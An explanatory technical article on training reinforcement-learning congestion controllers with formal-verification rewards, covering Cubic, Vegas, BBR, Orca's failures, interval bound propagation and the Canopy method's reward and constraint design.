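# Formal verification as a training reward or constraint for reinforcement learning controllers

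## Congestion control by reinforcement learning and how it fails

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, adjusting it to increase the numerical reward its actions receive. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement on every input in some range. Engineers who use both tend to train a controller first and verify it afterwards, but they can also run the verifier during training and base part of the reward on how close the controller comes to provably good behaviour. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) develops this second approach for Internet congestion control, the task of deciding how fast a computer should send data. The method is now called *Canopy*. Congestion control is a convenient test bed because the controller repeatedly makes one small numerical decision whose results are easy to measure.

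### Windows, queues and buffers

Data crosses the Internet in packets, commonly of about 1,500 bytes. The receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive. The round-trip time is the time between sending a packet and getting its acknowledgement. A sender learns about the path almost entirely from these acknowledgements. It controls its speed mainly through the congestion window, the amount of data it may have in the network before it must wait for acknowledgements.

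A link that carries 48 megabits per second (Mbps) and has a minimum round-trip time of 20 milliseconds has a bandwidth-delay product (BDP) of 960,000 bits, which is 120 kilobytes or 80 packets. The BDP is the link's rate multiplied by its minimum round-trip time, and it is the amount of data that exactly fills the path. A sender whose window is smaller than the BDP is idle for part of each round trip, while a larger window leaves surplus packets waiting in a buffer, which is memory in front of the link. The time they wait is called queueing delay. Engineers usually give buffer sizes as multiples of the BDP, so a 2 BDP buffer on this link holds 160 packets. With that buffer, a single sender gets the following results.

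| Congestion window | Throughput | Packets waiting | Queueing delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 packets | 24 Mbps | 0 | 0 ms |
| 80 packets | 48 Mbps | 0 | 0 ms |
| 120 packets | 48 Mbps | 40 | 10 ms |
| 240 packets | 48 Mbps | 160 | 40 ms |
| above 240 packets | at most 48 Mbps | 160 | 40 ms, and the link drops packets |

So the best window is 80 packets or slightly more. But the sender knows neither the 48 nor the 160, and the available capacity changes whenever other traffic comes or goes. Traffic on real paths is also less regular than in the table. *Verifying the Performance of Network Control Algorithms* (Arun, 2023) points out that Wi-Fi equipment sends packets in bursts to save overhead, so the acknowledgements come back in bursts and the sender responds with a burst of its own. A burst can overflow the buffer even when the window is well under 240 packets.

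### Cubic, Vegas and BBR

Most traffic runs on rules that people wrote by hand, and the rules differ mainly in what they treat as a sign of congestion.

For Cubic the sign is a lost packet. Linux, Windows and Apple systems all use Cubic by default, according to Xu, Ha and colleagues, in *RFC 9438*, the standards document that specifies it. On a loss, Cubic stores the current window as W_max, cuts the window to 0.7 of that value, and then grows it along a cubic curve:

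W(t) = C × (t − K)³ + W_max

Here t is the time since the cut, K is the time the curve needs to get back to W_max, and C sets how fast the window grows. The window climbs quickly, flattens out near the size at which packets were last lost, and then accelerates again to find new capacity. On the example link, packets are lost when the window reaches about 240 packets, and Cubic cuts it to 168. That is still 88 more than the path needs, so the queue never empties and queueing delay never falls below 22 ms. Engineers call this bufferbloat. If the buffer instead holds only 16 packets, loss occurs at 96, Cubic cuts the window to 67, and the link runs partly idle until the window recovers.

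Vegas reacts to delay instead, and aims to slow down before packets are lost. In *TCP Vegas*, Brakmo and Peterson compute the rate the sender would get if no packets were waiting (window divided by the smallest round-trip time seen) and compare it with the actual rate. With a window of 120 packets, the expected rate on the example link is 6,000 packets per second and the actual rate is 4,000. Multiplying the difference of 2,000 by the smallest round-trip time, 20 ms, gives the queue length of 40 packets. Vegas grows the window when this estimate is below one packet, shrinks it when the estimate is above three, and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so here it settles at 81 to 83 packets with under a millisecond of queueing delay. This result depends heavily on the delay measurement. In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note that controllers of this family are sensitive to measurement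 noise and may leave bandwidth unused.

BBR calculates the bandwidth-delay product directly. Its third version, described in the March 2026 draft *BBR Congestion Control* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026), multiplies the highest delivery rate from recent probing by the lowest round-trip time from the last ten seconds, and tries to keep about that much data in flight. BBR also paces its packets at roughly the estimated bandwidth, because 80 packets sent all at once would queue even if the bandwidth-delay product is 80 packets. It tolerates up to 2% loss per round trip while probing, partly because Cubic needs more than 40 seconds between losses to sustain 10 gigabits per second over a 100 ms path, which Cardwell and colleagues consider difficult to achieve in practice.

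Each of these rules is based on an assumption about the network and performs badly where that assumption is wrong. But the rules are short enough to read, and people have analysed their limits for decades.

### Orca: a neural network that corrects Cubic

A learned controller replaces some or all of the hand-written rule with a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the *state* is what the controller observes, here the last several sets of network measurements. The *action* is the adjustment it makes, and the *reward* is a number that scores the result. The *policy* is the function from states to actions, here the neural network. Training changes the neural network's weights to increase the total reward over a run, with later rewards usually counting slightly less than earlier ones.

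Some designs hand the whole job to the network, such as Aurora, which maps a history of latency, throughput and loss to changes in the sending rate. Sage learns from data collected from existing hand-written controllers. Abbasloo, Yen and Chao (2020), in *Classic Meets Modern*, argued that clean-slate designs suffer from overhead, trouble converging and poor performance in network conditions they have not seen. Their alternative, Orca, keeps Cubic. Cubic goes on adjusting the window with every acknowledgement, and at regular intervals a neural network rescales the result:

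window = 2^(2a) × Cubic's window, with a between −1 and 1

An output of a = 0 leaves Cubic's window unchanged, a = 1 multiplies it by four, and a = −1 divides it by four. When Cubic has just cut its window to 168 packets on the example link, Orca can set the window anywhere from 42 to 672, and an output of about −0.54 would give the ideal window of 80. This range is attractive because it lets Orca correct Cubic's window, but it also gives a lot of control to a neural network whose decisions nobody can interpret.

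The network receives six measurements per interval: average throughput, average loss rate, average queueing delay, the number of valid acknowledgements, the time since the last report, and a smoothed round-trip time. Yang and colleagues give its reward as

reward = [(throughput − ζ × loss) / delay′] ÷ [maximum throughput / minimum delay]

where ζ sets how much a loss costs. The term delay′ equals the minimum delay as long as the measured delay stays within β times that minimum, with β somewhat above 1, and equals the measured delay otherwise. Small queues therefore cost nothing. Reading delay as the whole round trip, and with β close to 1, the example link pays 1 for a window of 80 packets, 0.67 for 120, 0.5 for 40 and 0.33 for 240. In other words, Orca's reward rates a permanently full buffer as worse than a half-used link. Dividing by the best observed values puts slow and fast links on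 the same scale.

What training maximises is the expected value of this reward over the runs that the controller itself generates:

J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t × r(s_t, a_t) ]

Here π is the policy, r(s_t, a_t) is the reward at step t, γ is the discount on later rewards, and E is an average over training runs. Yang and colleagues follow Orca in training on many emulated links at once. They use 256 links, each with a constant capacity between 6 and 192 Mbps, a minimum round-trip time between 4 and 400 ms, and a buffer of 2 BDP. If a controller earns nearly full reward on 255 of these links but only half on the last, the average falls by about 0.2%. A change that causes this loss will still raise the average if it gains slightly more than that on the other links.

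The network's output in states that never come up in training has no effect on the objective. J can be written as a sum over states, each weighted by how often the controller visits it, so an unvisited state has weight zero. The output there is a by-product of network weights tuned for other states. It is often sensible, which is why learned controllers work at all outside their training set, but nothing in the objective requires it to be. In *Mutant*, Pappone, Sacco and Esposito make a related complaint that machine-learned congestion control in general relies on extensive training and specific network configurations.

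### Two ways Orca went wrong

Yang and colleagues looked for such behaviour using traces, which are scripted sequences of network conditions. They built several traces by hand, with frequent but controlled changes in available bandwidth.

On one of these, Orca mostly kept up with the changing bandwidth. The experimenters then added uniform random noise of up to ±5% to the delay measurement given to the neural network, so a true delay of 20 ms could appear as anything from 19 to 21 ms. Real networks produce errors like this when, for example, the return path is congested or receivers hold back acknowledgements. With the noise, Orca left much of the link unused. Shortly before 11.4 seconds into the run, the noisy round-trip time was near the minimum, a clear signal to send more, but Orca kept its window small. It had chosen a larger window for a similar reading in the run without noise.

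The experiment shows that small errors can make whole runs diverge, which is bad enough for someone using the connection. The plot does not quite establish that a 5% change to one input flips the output. Orca's state includes several past intervals and five other measurements, and the two runs had different histories by 11.4 seconds, so the network's inputs were not nearly identical in every respect.

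The other failure occurred without noise, on a different hand-built trace. At around 17 seconds, delay was low and Cubic had raised its window above 100 packets to fill the free capacity, but Orca kept cutting the window to below 50. By the rescaling formula, the neural network's output was below −0.5, more than halfway to the strongest cut available, when the obvious choice was to leave Cubic's window unchanged. The sending rate collapsed and stayed low for a long time.

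The problem probably persists because of feedback. A small window keeps the queue empty and throughput low, and if the deterministic neural network responds to those conditions by cutting the window, it will cut it again the next time it observes them. Yang and colleagues add that Orca can also rapidly enlarge the window when it should not, causing lasting delay and packet loss.

They attribute these failures to gaps in training, arguing that low rewards would have corrected the learner's actions if it had encountered these inputs. This explanation is consistent with the objective above and with the fact that bandwidth fluctuates in the failing traces but did not on the training links. It is still an inference, because a network can also handle familiar inputs badly if training stops early or settles on a mediocre solution. Researchers also cannot use traces designed to expose failures to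 estimate how often failures occur on ordinary connections.

### What a proof adds to a test

More testing cannot cover every input the controller might receive. Even if the controller looked only at delay over the last five intervals, trying 100 levels for each interval would take ten billion tests, and values between those levels would remain untested. The controller also uses five other measurements, which would multiply the number of combinations further.

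Formal verification tries to prove a property of a neural network, namely that every input in a given set produces an output in another given set. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the controller must not increase the window if queueing delay has exceeded some multiple of the round-trip time over a given period. The verifier reasons about the whole input set at once, whereas a test covers only the inputs it includes. If verification succeeds, the result is a certificate, a machine-checkable proof that the property holds for every input in the set, however unlikely.

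Unlike a failed test, which gives a definite counterexample, a failed proof doesn't always mean that the controller violates the property. The verifier's approximations may have been too coarse to rule out a violation. A certificate covers only the stated property on the stated inputs. If that property concerns a single decision, the certificate doesn't establish how the network path will behave next or how the controller will respond.

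Another drawback of using a yes-or-no verdict in training is that when a controller fails verification, the designer can only train another, which may fail as well. Yang and colleagues therefore convert the proof attempt into a verifier reward between 0 and 1 and mix it with the ordinary reward throughout training.

### Four meanings of "worst case"

The argument for using formal verification to train congestion controllers rests on the worst case, a term that writers on congestion control use for at least four quantities.

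A verifier bounds the worst output for a set of inputs, such as the smallest window the controller might choose in any state where delay has been low. The bound does not depend on how likely each input is. Because verifiers approximate, this *certified* worst case is the worst output the verifier cannot rule out, and the true worst case may be milder.

Researchers commonly report tail delay as p95, the delay that 5% of measurements in a test run exceed. A one-minute run with a measurement every 20 ms yields 3,000 measurements, and the 150 above p95 can exceed it by any amount. The p95 value also depends on the traces used. Yang and colleagues write of "worst-case reliability" in their abstract, though the headline delay figures in their introduction are p95 values from emulated test traces. Those figures are useful, but they are not proven bounds on delay.

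Another way to test a controller is to search for the network conditions under which it performs worst. Chen and colleagues observe that earlier evaluations of congestion controllers mostly measured average behaviour under fixed or benign conditions. They instead train an adversary that varies the bandwidth, within limits, to make a particular controller perform badly. This search can find bad cases but cannot show that nothing worse exists. For hand-written controllers, Arun fills this gap by modelling the network as an adversary that may do anything within stated constraints. A program called a solver then either finds a sequence of network events that breaks a property or proves that there is none. The result depends heavily on the constraints, because if they are too loose, the adversary can defeat every possible controller and the analysis is useless.

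Finally, a controller can be judged by its largest shortfall from the best achievable result. This measure excludes low throughput that no controller could prevent, such as when a link drops to 1 Mbps. Arun found that, for values common in practice, congestion controllers can be more than a factor of ten from optimal. In a milder case, the classic rule that adds one packet per round trip and halves the window on loss could fall to 50% utilisation even with a buffer of 2 BDP, where simple models predict full utilisation.

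A controller can score perfectly on some of these measures and badly on another. For example, a controller that always holds its window at 10 packets satisfies the property "never shrink the window while delay is low" on every input. On the example link, it causes no queueing delay, so its p95 delay is the best possible, but it delivers only 6 Mbps out of 48.

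## How bounds on a network's output become a reward

At every training step, Canopy's verifier uses the neural network's current weights to compute a range that is sure to contain every window the controller could choose under certain conditions. It then compares this range with the acceptable windows. The formulas below for properties, scores and rewards come from C3, the December 2024 version of the paper. The revised paper, *Canopy: Property-Driven Learning for Congestion Control*, appeared at the computer systems conference EuroSys in April 2026, according to *Publications and Related Works*, the paper list of LDOS, a research project at the University of Texas at Austin.

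### The two properties

Yang and colleagues define a property by two sets, X and Y. X contains the measurement histories that the property covers, and Y contains the acceptable decisions. Each history consists of the last k sets of measurements. The controller satisfies the property if every history in X leads to a decision in Y.

Their performance property has two cases. Write w_i for the window at step i, and scale queueing delay to run from 0 to 1.

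- High delay: if the last k delays all lie between 0.75 and 1, then w_i ≤ w_(i−1).
- Low delay: if the last k delays all lie between 0 and 0.25, then w_i ≥ w_(i−1).

The low-delay case rules out the kind of repeated cuts that made Orca's sending rate collapse.

The property leaves much of the controller's behavior for the ordinary reward to handle. Suppose 1 on the delay scale means a full buffer. On the example link (48 Mbps, 20 ms, room for 160 packets), a full buffer adds 40 ms, so the high-delay case starts at 30 ms and the low-delay case ends at 10 ms. For a steady sender, those delays correspond to windows of 200 and 120 packets. Between them the property has no effect, so a controller could hold its window at 180 packets forever, adding 25 ms of needless delay. The property also has no effect while delay is moving from one range to the other. Where it does apply, it restricts only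 the direction of a change, so a controller that quarters its window under high delay satisfies it as fully as one that trims the window by 2%.

The property applies to the final window, after the network's output a has rescaled Cubic's window, so the network has to compensate for Cubic's changes. If the previous window was 100 packets and Cubic now proposes 120, then under high delay the network must output about −0.13 or less. If Cubic had stayed at 100, an output of 0 would have satisfied the property.

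The robustness property deals with noise, the cause of Orca's other failure. An error of up to 5% in the measurements may change the window by at most 1%:

|π(s × (1 + η)) − π(s)| ≤ 0.01 × π(s), for every η between −0.05 and 0.05

Here π(s) is the window the controller chooses after the measurements s. The formula scales all measurements, but in Yang and colleagues' experiments the noise affects only queueing delay. If the controller would choose 100 packets without noise, it must choose between 99 and 101 with it. Under Orca's formula, a can then change by only about 0.007 on a scale from −1 to 1. Yang and colleagues want a limit this strict because small errors at each step could otherwise build up over a run. A network that ignores delay would satisfy the property perfectly, so the property has to be used alongside the ordinary reward.

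### Passing a range through a network

The verifier uses abstract interpretation, a technique developed in the 1970s for checking ordinary software. It runs a program on a description of a set of values instead of on a single value. The resulting description must cover every result those values could produce, but it may also include results that never occur. Allowing these extra results reduces the computation needed.

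Canopy describes sets as boxes, with one range for each variable. Applied to neural networks, abstract interpretation with boxes goes by the name of interval bound propagation. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed how to train large image classifiers with it. Each range has a centre c and a half-width e, so the range from 0.75 to 1 has c = 0.875 and e = 0.125. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights M, and it transforms the box as follows:

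(c, e) → (M × c, |M| × e)

|M| is the matrix M with every minus sign removed. The centre moves exactly as an ordinary input would. The half-widths always add up, because a weight of −2 stretches a range as much as a weight of 2. If the layer also adds a constant, the constant shifts the centre and leaves the half-width alone.

Between linear layers, networks apply an activation function to each value. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Orca's network uses leaky ReLU, which shrinks them toward zero. Neither function's output ever decreases as its input grows, so the verifier only has to apply the function to the two ends of each range. The same shortcut works for Orca's window formula because the window grows with a.

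Gowal and colleagues estimate that the whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. Exact verification methods can take exponentially longer, which makes them impractical inside a training loop.

### Why the bounds are loose

Consider a toy network with a single input x, the delay, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(2x − 1.5)

a = 0.8 × h₂ − 0.6 × h₁

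For the high-delay case, x runs from 0.75 to 1. The first neuron has centre 2 × 0.875 − 1 = 0.75 and half-width 2 × 0.125 = 0.25, so h₁ lies between 0.5 and 1. By the same calculation, h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5. Neither range contains negative values, so ReLU leaves both unchanged. The output has centre 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.6 × 0.75 = −0.25 and half-width 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.35, so it ranges from −0.6 to 0.1. If Cubic's window equals the previous window, the property requires a to be zero or less, and the proof fails because the computed range extends to 0.1.

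But this network never violates the property. For delays between 0.75 and 1, its output simplifies to 0.4x − 0.6, which lies between −0.3 and −0.2. The bound of 0.1 comes from combining the largest h₂, which occurs at x = 1, with the smallest h₁, which occurs at x = 0.75, even though the delay can't have both values at once. A box records a range for each neuron but not the fact that the two neurons rise together.

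*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives the general formula for networks without activation functions. With two layers M₁ and M₂, the true half-width of the output is |M₂M₁| × e, while interval bound propagation gives |M₂| × |M₁| × e. Positive and negative effects can cancel if the verifier multiplies the matrices before removing the minus signs, but not if it removes the signs layer by layer. In the toy network, the true half-width is 0.05 and the computed one is 0.35, seven times as much. The paper also shows that in freshly initialised networks of this kind, the bounds loosen exponentially with the number of layers and more slowly with the number of neurons per layer. Orca's network has only two hidden layers of 256 neurons, which probably helps limit this loosening.

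Verifiers with tighter bounds exist, but they have mostly turned out worse for training image classifiers. Gowal and colleagues found that a network trained with these crude bounds adapts until the bounds become tight. On a standard set of handwritten digits, they cut the verified error rate from the previous best of 19.32% to 8.05%. The verified error rate is the share of test images for which a verifier could not guarantee the right answer when every pixel may change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Interval bound propagation remains at the core of all recent leading methods for training classifiers with guarantees, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). However, it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Mao and colleagues attribute this loss to the restrictive pattern of signs that the weights must follow for the bounds to be tight, which limits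 the functions the network can represent.

### Cutting the input into components

A simple way to tighten the bounds is to cut the input range into N slices, or components, and bound each one separately. Cutting the toy network's delay range at 0.875 gives output bounds of −0.45 to −0.1 for the lower half and −0.4 to −0.05 for the upper half. Both are entirely negative, so the proof now succeeds without any change to the network.

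| Components | Computed output range, all components together | Excess over the true width of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.60 to 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | −0.45 to −0.05 | 0.30 |
| 5 | −0.36 to −0.14 | 0.12 |
| 50 | −0.306 to −0.194 | 0.012 |

The excess is inversely proportional to N. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) derives a similar result for ReLU networks in general, provided every input range is cut into N pieces. This takes a lot of computation when there are several inputs. If the history contains five delays and the verifier cuts each range into five, it has to check 5⁵ = 3,125 boxes. Canopy uses only five boxes in total for each case during training and 50 during evaluation, so its bounds probably improve by less than the table suggests.

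Even five components slow training considerably, because the performance property has two cases and so needs ten checks per step. Yang and colleagues measured 29.6 training epochs per second for Orca without a verifier, 17.7 with one component, 6.2 with five and 3.4 with ten. Each additional component therefore adds roughly 25 milliseconds per epoch. They chose N = 5 to balance precision against training speed.

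### From a range to a score

Yang and colleagues reject the obvious reward, 1 if the proof succeeds and 0 if it fails, because there are many more ways to fail a property than to satisfy it, so the reward would almost always be 0. A learner improves by comparing outcomes, and this reward would give a network that is close to a proof the same score as one that is far from it.

They use a score D instead, which compares the computed output range with the acceptable set Y:

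- D = 0 if the range lies entirely outside Y.
- D = 1 if the range lies entirely inside Y.
- Otherwise, D is the fraction of the range that lies inside Y.

For the performance property, the range covers the change in the window since the previous step. For the robustness property, it covers the percentage difference from the window the controller would choose without noise. If noise could move a window of 100 packets to anywhere from 98 to 102, half of that range lies in the acceptable band of 99 to 101, so D is 0.5.

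D measures how much the verifier can prove, which may be less than what is true. With a Cubic window and a previous window of 100, the toy network never violates the property in the high-delay case, but it scores only 0.79 when the verifier uses one component. It scores 1 when the verifier uses two. A learner can therefore raise D either by behaving better or by becoming easier to verify.

Yang and colleagues describe this reward as a smooth measure of how close the controller is to provable compliance, but D is flat where the range misses Y entirely. Under high delay with a previous window of 100, a controller whose possible windows run from 101 to 110 scores 0, and so does one whose windows run from 300 to 400. A small improvement in either controller leaves its score at 0. This may matter less early in training, because loose bounds produce wide ranges that usually overlap Y. It matters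 more with many components, because each then has a narrow range that tends to fall wholly inside or outside Y.

The robustness property largely avoids this problem. Its input range always includes the actual measurement, and the window for that measurement is acceptable by definition, so the output range always overlaps Y. If the verifier splits the input range into components, some of them can still score 0.

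### One training step

Suppose Cubic's window and the previous window are both 100 packets, and the verifier treats each delay range as a single component. It replaces the last k delay readings with the range from 0.75 to 1, leaves the other measurements unchanged, and computes a range for the network's output. Then it does the same with delays from 0 to 0.25. Say the results are as follows.

| | High delay | Low delay |
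|---|---|---|
| Network's output a | −0.2 to 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.3 |
| Resulting window | 76 to 115 | 107 to 152 |
| Acceptable window | at most 100 | at least 100 |
| Score D | 0.62 | 1 |

In the high-delay case, about 24 of the 39 packets between the smallest and largest window lie at or below 100, which gives a score of 0.62. The verifier reward is the average of the two scores, about 0.81.

Canopy then mixes this with the raw reward, the one Orca already had:

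total reward = (1 − λ) × raw reward + λ × verifier reward

Yang and colleagues used a verifier weight λ of 0.25 for their main results. With a raw reward of 0.7 and a verifier reward of 0.81, the total is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.81, or about 0.727. Gowal and colleagues mix ordinary and provable accuracy in the same way, but they start with all the weight on ordinary accuracy and gradually shift weight toward provable accuracy. They also widen the input ranges gradually from zero. Yang and colleagues describe no such schedule.

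The verifier checks both cases at every step, whatever the real delay is. Even if the queue stays empty for a whole run, the verifier reward reflects what the network would do with a full queue.

If a change to the weights lowers the top of the high-delay output range from 0.1 to 0.05, the largest possible window falls from 115 to 107. D then rises to 0.77 and the total reward to 0.746. A yes-or-no reward would stay at 0 because the proof still fails.

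The learner can also gain by lowering the bottom of the range. If the top stays at 0.1 while the bottom drops from −0.2 to −1, the possible windows run from 25 to 115. A larger fraction of them is acceptable, so D rises to 0.83 and the total reward to 0.754. This increases the reward more than halving the possible overshoot does, even though the certified worst case hasn't improved and the controller may now cut its window by three quarters. The raw reward will discourage such cuts if they waste capacity, but only on links where delay actually gets that high. A score based on how far the range extends beyond 100 packets would not reward lowering the bottom.

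With several components, the reward also depends on how their scores are combined, and the 2024 paper gives no rule for this. Suppose the verifier uses five components for the high-delay case, and the possible windows are 80 to 95 for four of them and 105 to 110 for the fifth. Averaging the five scores gives 0.8, merging the ranges into one from 80 to 110 before scoring gives 0.67, and taking the lowest score gives 0. Someone reimplementing the method would have to choose one of these, and the choice affects how much a single bad region lowers the reward.

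Orca's reinforcement learning algorithm, TD3, trains on the total reward. It trains a second neural network to predict future reward from the current state and action, then adjusts the controller towards actions with higher predictions. This suits the raw reward, which depends on the action the controller has just taken. The verifier reward depends on the controller's weights and on its outputs for a range of hypothetical delays, so changing that action has no direct effect on the step's verifier reward. When Gowal and colleagues trained classifiers, the training algorithm could calculate how each weight affected the bounds and adjust it accordingly. The verifier reward still has some effect on training in Canopy, since its controllers finished with a higher verifier reward than Orca's. Yang and colleagues did not test whether adjusting the weights directly using the bounds would work better.

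### What one certificate covers

If every component of a case scores 1, the verifier has a certificate for that case. In the worked step, the certificate for the low-delay case proves that the controller would have chosen a window of at least 107 packets whatever values between 0 and 0.25 the last k delays had taken, with everything else as observed.

The certificate is considerably limited because only the delay readings are ranges. The network's five other measurements, Cubic's window and the previous window all keep their observed values, so the certificate would not apply if throughput had been slightly lower.

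Delay readings and the smoothed round-trip time are also connected, since both rise when a queue builds up on a real path. If the verifier checks the high-delay case while the queue is empty, it combines high delay readings with a round-trip time near the minimum, which a real path would rarely produce for long. A certificate from that check is weak evidence about a full queue, where both would be high. The check is more realistic when delay is already high.

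The verifier reward covers the worst case over delay, but it also depends on the other measurements at each step, which come from the links in the training set and which training still averages over. Canopy therefore accounts for some delays that ordinary reinforcement learning would miss, but not for combinations of throughput and loss that never come up in training.

In one respect, the robustness certificate is stronger than the property requires. The property's formula applies the same percentage error to every delay reading in the history, while the certificate uses a box that lets each reading vary separately. The certificate therefore also covers a history in which one reading is 5% too high and the next 5% too low. Separate errors are closer to real measurement noise, but allowing them makes the proof harder.

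A certificate also applies only to the exact weights that the verifier checked. The next training update changes those weights, so certificates from training provide a reward but guarantee nothing about the finished controller. Yang and colleagues checked the finished controller by running the verifier again at every decision in their test runs, with 50 components. Each of those certificates covers one decision. Even a certificate for every decision in a run would not guarantee good throughput, because a controller that always holds its window at 10 packets would also receive them.

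## Reward term, adjustable penalty and hard constraint compared

A designer who needs a certified controller would look for the one with the highest expected raw reward, subject to the constraint that it provably satisfies the property. Yang and colleagues simplify this problem so that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle it, but solving the simplified problem no longer guarantees that the controller satisfies the property.

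### From a constraint to a weighted sum

Write R(π) for the expected raw reward of a controller π over a run. The problem is then

maximise R(π), subject to a certificate that π satisfies the property

Yang and colleagues restate the condition in terms of the verifier reward. Let V(π) be the expected verifier reward over a run, discounted like the raw reward. It reaches its maximum, V_max, when the verifier reward is 1 at every step, so the condition becomes V(π) = V_max. This is already weaker than the original condition, because V is an average over runs that the controller itself generates, and a controller can reach V_max without a certificate for states those runs never visit.

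The next step is to build the Lagrangian, which moves the condition into the objective and charges a price μ for falling short:

L(π, μ) = R(π) + μ × (V(π) − V_max), with μ ≥ 0

The bracket is zero for a fully certified controller and negative for any other. An opponent who sees the controller and then picks μ to minimise L cannot lower L for a certified controller, because L then equals the raw reward whatever the value of μ. For any other controller, the opponent can drive L towards minus infinity by raising μ without limit. The controller that does best against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

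Training has to work in the opposite order, by setting μ, training a controller for it, and then adjusting μ. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019), whose method Yang and colleagues cite, gives conditions under which both orders lead to the same answer. The designer must allow mixtures of controllers, which means drawing one controller at random before a run and using it throughout. A mixture's scores are then weighted averages of its members' scores. Some controller must also satisfy the constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). No controller can do that here, because nothing scores above V_max. Le and colleagues suggest loosening the constraint slightly in such cases, for example to 99.9% of V_max.

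Yang and colleagues then simplify further. They keep μ fixed during training, and they train a single controller instead of a mixture. They also drop μ × V_max, which is the same for every controller once μ is fixed. This leaves R(π) + μ × V(π). Dividing by 1 + μ and writing λ for μ / (1 + μ) gives Canopy's objective:

(1 − λ) × R(π) + λ × V(π)

The verifier weight of 0.25 corresponds to μ = 1/3, so giving up one point of raw reward increases the combined reward only if the verifier reward rises by more than three points. At λ = 0.5, the verifier reward must rise by more than one point.

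Dropping the constant is harmless only because μ is now fixed. In the full method, the gap between V and V_max determines whether μ should rise. Canopy's objective sets no required verifier score, so training can end at any score. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the result may violate the property on some inputs, and add that deep learning seldom finds the best solution even to the simplified problem.

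### What a fixed weight cannot select

Suppose training could produce only three controllers. The table shows their total reward for several verifier weights, with each controller's raw and verifier scores in brackets.

| λ | A (0.9, 0.3) | B (0.65, 0.55) | C (0.4, 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.90** | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | **0.75** | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 0.4 | **0.66** | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.68** |
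| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.58 | **0.81** |

A beats B whenever λ is below 0.5, and C beats B whenever λ is above about 0.385. Together these ranges cover every value of λ, so no value selects B. The best controller changes directly from A to C at a λ of about 0.435. But if the verifier score must be at least 0.5, B is the best single controller, because A fails the requirement and C has a much lower raw score.

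Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain in *Position* that, as a general rule, a fixed weight can select only points on the outer, convex edge of a plot of all achievable score pairs. B lies in a dent in that edge, so no fixed weight can select it. They also object that a weight sets an exchange rate between the scores, not a level for either, so reaching a given level takes trial and error. In one of their examples, finding the weight that removed half of a network's parameters took seven full training runs. Lowering the weight also relaxes the requirement, though the change looks like routine tuning.

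These objections apply to Canopy if the property is a requirement. Yang and colleagues chose λ = 0.25 because it performed best among the values they tried, not because it achieved a stated verifier score. If the property is only guidance towards better behaviour, the weighted sum is easier to defend, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt soft preferences from their criticism.

A fixed reward can also enforce a hard requirement in some settings. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows how to change the rewards so that ordinary reinforcement learning, without safety constraints, still finds an optimal safe controller. This works most naturally when a violation is a definite event, because the penalty for one violation can be set higher than anything the controller could gain from it. A large enough penalty is harder to set with verifier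 scores. If every uncertified controller's verifier score were at least 0.1 below V_max, and raw scores differed by at most 1, any μ above 10 would select the best certified controller. But a neural network's weights vary continuously, so its verifier score may fall short by 0.001 or less, and μ would then have to exceed 1,000.

### Adjusting the multiplier

The usual alternative is to state the required level and let the price respond to it:

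μ ← max(0, μ + step size × (required score − V(π)))

The adjustable penalty's weight rises while the controller falls short of the requirement and drops when the controller exceeds it. Ramirez and colleagues note that a fixed weight is the special case where the step size for updating the weight is zero.

However, an adjustable penalty doesn't automatically find B. Suppose the required score is 0.5, the step size is 1, and training finds the best controller for each penalty weight μ. At μ = 0 that is A, which falls short by 0.2, so μ rises to 0.2, then 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Once μ exceeds about 0.77, C is the best controller. It exceeds the required score by 0.45, so μ drops to 0.35 and A is best again. Training switches between A and C indefinitely, with about nine rounds of A for every four of C.

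Le and colleagues turn this into a solution by returning a mixture of all the controllers found along the way. Drawing A nine times out of thirteen and C otherwise gives an average verifier score of 0.5 and an average raw score of 0.75, well above B's 0.65. But more than two thirds of connections would run under A, whose verifier score is 0.3, and their users get no benefit from C's good behaviour on other connections. B is the better choice for a property that should hold on every connection. Mixing does not help if the requirement is V_max, because the average can reach the maximum only if every controller in the mixture does.

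In practice, training changes a network in small steps and can settle on solutions that an exact search would miss. Ramirez and colleagues demonstrate this on a small problem, minimising cos x while keeping sin x below a limit, with x between 0 and π/2. Every fixed penalty weight leads to an end of the range, but the solution lies between the ends. An adjustable multiplier found the solution at every limit they tested, provided the update rule had enough damping to suppress oscillation. They also caution that a constraint satisfied on training data may fail on new data.

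### Getting the bounds into the weights

How to set the size of the penalty is a separate choice from how to pass the verifier's result to the network. Canopy passes it as a reward, which works with almost any verifier and reinforcement learning algorithm, even if the verifier's calculations cannot be differentiated. But the learner receives only a single number per step, which doesn't identify the network weights that caused a proof to fail.

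A training program can instead treat the bound as part of the loss and differentiate through it, as Gowal and colleagues did for image classifiers. In the toy network, the upper bound under high delay was 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1, just over the limit of 0. Each reduction of 0.1 in the first weight lowers the bound by 0.05, so cutting that weight from 0.8 to 0.6 brings the bound to 0 and completes the proof. Differentiation calculates the effect of every weight on the bound at once, whereas with rewards alone these effects have to be found by trial and error.

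The score D would be a poor loss for this purpose because it is flat in places. The amount by which the bound exceeds its limit would work better, since its gradient is nonzero wherever the proof fails.

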